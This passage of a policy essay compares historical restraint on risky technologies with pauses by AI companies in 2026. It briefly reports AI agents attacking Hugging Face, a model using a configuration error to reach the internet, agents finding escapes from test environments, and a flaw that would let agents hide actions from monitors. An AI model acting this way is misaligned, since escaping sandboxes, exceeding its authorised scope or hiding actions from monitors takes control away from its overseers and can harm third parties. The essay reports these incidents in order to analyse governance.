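The state bans stop cloud seeding, the most easily reversed technology discussed here, but Florida's ban can't keep out a stratospheric haze created elsewhere. Bans could prevent such a haze only if so many places adopted them that operators had nowhere to launch from.

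Private investment has continued. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in 2025 and said it would deploy the system only for governments. Investors who have spent that much will want a customer, so they have a stake in whether governments use the technology, which governments have barely discussed. Britain, by contrast, committed about £57 million of public money to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, so at least those results will be held by people who don't need to sell anything.

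### Votes on gene drives and mirror life

Conservationists have been more divided about gene drives. At a meeting in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. They instead adopted a policy of judging uses of synthetic biology case by case. The parties to the biodiversity convention had reached a similar position on gene drives in 2018.

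Neither vote was binding. National governments decide whether releases go ahead, because researchers need their permission to release an insect. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria, an international research project that hopes to use gene drives eventually, to stop all its work in the country. The mosquitoes the project had released there carried no gene drive. The order stopped more than the IUCN's proposed moratorium could have, although the government had not shown that the mosquitoes were dangerous.

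The disagreement about gene drives is partly about what people would lose under a moratorium. A country without malaria would lose little, while a country where the disease kills thousands of children may want to keep the option of using a drive. But a self-spreading drive wouldn't stay in the country that chose it.

The case for restraint is much easier to make for mirror bacteria. Nobody expects to profit from them soon, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. Several scientists who had worked towards mirror cells joined the call to stop, so some of those holding back would otherwise have gone ahead. UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Restraint has required almost no sacrifice so far, and would face a real test if a laboratory came close to building a mirror bacterium.

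### Who gets to decide

Scientists also led the restraint of the 1970s. When researchers returned to Asilomar in 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, critics objected that its model of self-regulation had left the public out. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, had argued this for years. In his view, the scientists defined the problem as laboratory safety, which they were best placed to solve, and set aside questions about weapons, commerce and whether people wanted the technology at all, so the public could only ask whether the experts had done a good job.

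The organisers could reply that a narrow question helped them reach agreement in three and a half days. Vermeer makes a similar point in his comparison of AI with older technologies. Researchers could solve the problem of laboratory safety together, but the later debate on editing human embryos involved ethics and many more interested parties, and reached no such consensus.

But the public did get involved in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, asked for a three-month halt to the riskier gene-splicing experiments. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, which the council made law in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of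 biotechnology. This is only one city, but it is weak evidence against the idea that lay people would simply have banned what they didn't understand.

### RAND's four models for AI

Vermeer, writing for RAND in 2024, considered how governments had handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thought the right governance model for AI would depend on what kind of AI people developed.

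The nuclear model may fit AI if AI poses serious dangers, takes enormous resources to build and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have built them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Vermeer attributes this limited spread partly to controls on uranium, plutonium, tests and missiles. An international body that controlled AI in a similar way would need to share the benefits, so that other countries had less reason to build their own systems.

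If AI turns out to pose little danger, he recommends treating it as the United States treated the early internet, when the government paid for research and let engineers set the standards. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he suggests the approach used for genetic engineering, in which researchers share norms and trusted institutions turn them into rules.

He treats encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, as a warning. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) feared that foreigners would use strong encryption to evade its eavesdropping. It tried to stop public funding of the research and warned the organisers of a scientific meeting that they might be breaking arms-export rules. After a public row, it reached a compromise with universities that lasted for a time. For two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions, and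 companies generally couldn't export strong versions unless they kept a spare key for the authorities.

The consensus broke down when banks, shops and hospitals began to need encryption for ordinary business. American software companies lost sales, while determined foreign users could get encryption anyway. Some manufacturers built in a weak "export-grade" option that attackers could still exploit long after the restrictions ended around 2000, so the rules made everyone less secure, including Americans. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any policy that relies on controlling software or model weights, or that sets national security against the economy.

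The comparison somewhat understates the case for AI controls, because encryption mainly protects its users. Its spread made banking safer, but giving criminals a model that can hack hospitals protects nobody. Vermeer's practical point still holds once a model's weights are public. An AI system can also move from one of his categories to another. The nuclear approach may suit a system while a company is training it, but inspection stops working once anyone can download a comparable system for free.

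His treatment of genetic engineering is less convincing. He classifies it as having no military use, though he leaves biological weapons out of the comparison. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus, and researchers kept to the Asilomar rules in laboratories that other researchers could visit. But in the same decade the Soviet government built a huge secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop weapons, in breach of a treaty it had helped to create. Russia admitted this only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

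### Promises and pauses at AI companies

The open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company stopped. Vermeer says people, including many of its authors and signatories, "promptly ignored" it. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company that July. Few of the people in charge of the largest AI training runs signed the letter, whereas the biologists of 1974 had asked for a halt to their own experiments.

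Vermeer expected a moratorium on AI to fail unless people agreed about the risks, but thought an alarming incident might change that. The break-ins of 2026 partly tested this prediction.

Early in 2026, companies were moving away from promises to stop. Anthropic had said since 2023 that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change was at least candid, because a promise to stop alone is harder to keep as rivals get closer. But it also meant that Anthropic was no longer promising to pause in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

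After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped using its most capable models in research clusters for certain tasks, such as those that could execute code. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In August it said it had also suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models intended for release. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, while the company gathered more evidence about its models' behaviour. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving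 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," Amodei wrote. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models eight days later, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their test environments. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company repaired them.

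The eleven-day pause was short, but it produced repairs that might otherwise have come after another break-in. But outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in the company's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

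OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic slowed down without a new incident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported the delay the same day in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic was using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, had moved dozens of engineers to safety and related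 work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in a close race, and then slowed down in one anyway. This was a real sacrifice. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says the company had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public just days earlier. But nobody can rely on a company to repeat a sacrifice it hasn't promised to make. Amodei himself says only a law would ensure wide compliance. He considers a complete halt hard to achieve and undesirable, and wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that fail safety standards.

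He also wants a compulsory wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successor. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and adding safeguards before each new threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they also asked for common standards, so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, and said the September pause had been a competitive disadvantage.

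In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was not much reassured. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its good practices, but to influence them it has to stay near the front, which pushes them to go faster. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the influence is not worth the added speed. He may be too harsh about the delay, which is the kind of costly step that critics had said no company would take. But the companies still decide for themselves how long to stop and when it is safe to resume.

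### The White House accord and the talks with China

Governments have added few binding rules. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce it. An auditor could make violations easier to see, but a company that ignored the auditor would face only embarrassment.

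That month the United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

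After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Bessent did not say how either side would check compliance, and the agreement does not slow the training of more capable models. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

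An incident channel is still worth having. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese hospitals, an early call could help China stop them and might prevent it from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But governments give up very little under these agreements, as they do under ENMOD.

### Comparing the cases

The table makes some rough judgements about each case.

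| Case | Actors | Profit at stake | Can outsiders see violations? | Substitutes | Agreement on the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Dozens of laboratories | Little | Often, in a small field | Other experiments | Fair |
| Weather warfare | A few air forces | Almost none | Sometimes | Ordinary weapons | Fair |
| CFCs | Dozens of producers | Moderate | Yes, from air samples | Yes, within years | Partial, later strong |
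| Solar geoengineering | A few states and start-ups | Little so far | Yes, at full scale | Cutting emissions | Weak |
| Gene drives | Dozens of laboratories | Little | Only with DNA tests | Bed nets, drugs, insecticides | Weak |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories | Little | Hardly | Mirror molecules | Fairly strong |
| Frontier AI | A handful of companies | Enormous | Hardly | Today's models | Weak but growing |

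Seven cases can't show which feature matters most, especially because the features affect one another. For example, DuPont found it easier to accept that CFCs were dangerous once it could hope to sell a substitute. But only the Montreal Protocol overcame a substantial commercial interest, and in that case there were good substitutes, violations were visible, and countries that stayed out faced a penalty.

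Frontier AI is easier to restrict in some ways because it has few developers, they depend on specialised chips, and their large data centres are easy to see from the air. But it is hard to see what a company is training inside a data centre, as the three weeks of unannounced training at OpenAI showed. Customers who have to wait for the next model can keep using the present one, which makes it a better substitute than it may seem. This helps developers less, because their profits may depend on being ahead.

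### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Many people oppose slowing down AI development because they expect somebody else would take the lead. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Amodei accepts part of this argument, and wrote in September that not building AI might simply give it to authoritarian powers. If a careful developer stops and a reckless one continues, the world gets the same technology with worse safeguards. The Soviet weapons programme shows that a government can sign an agreement and secretly do the opposite.

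This is a serious objection to a long halt by one country, but a weaker one to the pauses that have happened so far. The US government's AI testing centre estimated that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the American ones. If that lead is right, OpenAI's 11 days used up about 5 percent of it, and Anthropic's six weeks about 17 percent. Their American competitors are much closer, so the delays hurt each company's position against the other far more than they hurt the United States' position against China. A domestic law could solve the problem of competition between American companies without China's consent.

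Repeated delays add up, however. Suppose a company uses each model to help build the next, and a full cycle takes $c$ days. A compulsory wait of $w$ days slows it by a fraction

$$s = \frac{w}{c+w}.$$

A rival that starts $L$ months behind and keeps working at the leader's old speed will catch up after $L/s$ months. The table assumes a 120-day cycle and an eight-month lead.

| Wait per model | Slowdown | Time until the rival catches up |
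|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 6.4 years |
| 60 days | 33% | 2 years |
| 90 days | 43% | 19 months |

So the United States could probably adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait on its own and keep its lead for years. To keep the lead under a 90-day rule, it would need China to accept a similar rule or would have to slow China in some other way. American limits on chip exports are meant to do that. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, though the limits also give it a strong reason to catch up.

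The slowdown is probably smaller than the table shows, because a company can do other useful work while it waits. A rival that learns partly by copying the leader would slow down too. But if a rival steals the leader's weights, the lead disappears at once, however fast the leader was going. Anthropic's six-week delay is partly meant to make that theft harder, so it may protect more of the lead than it uses up.
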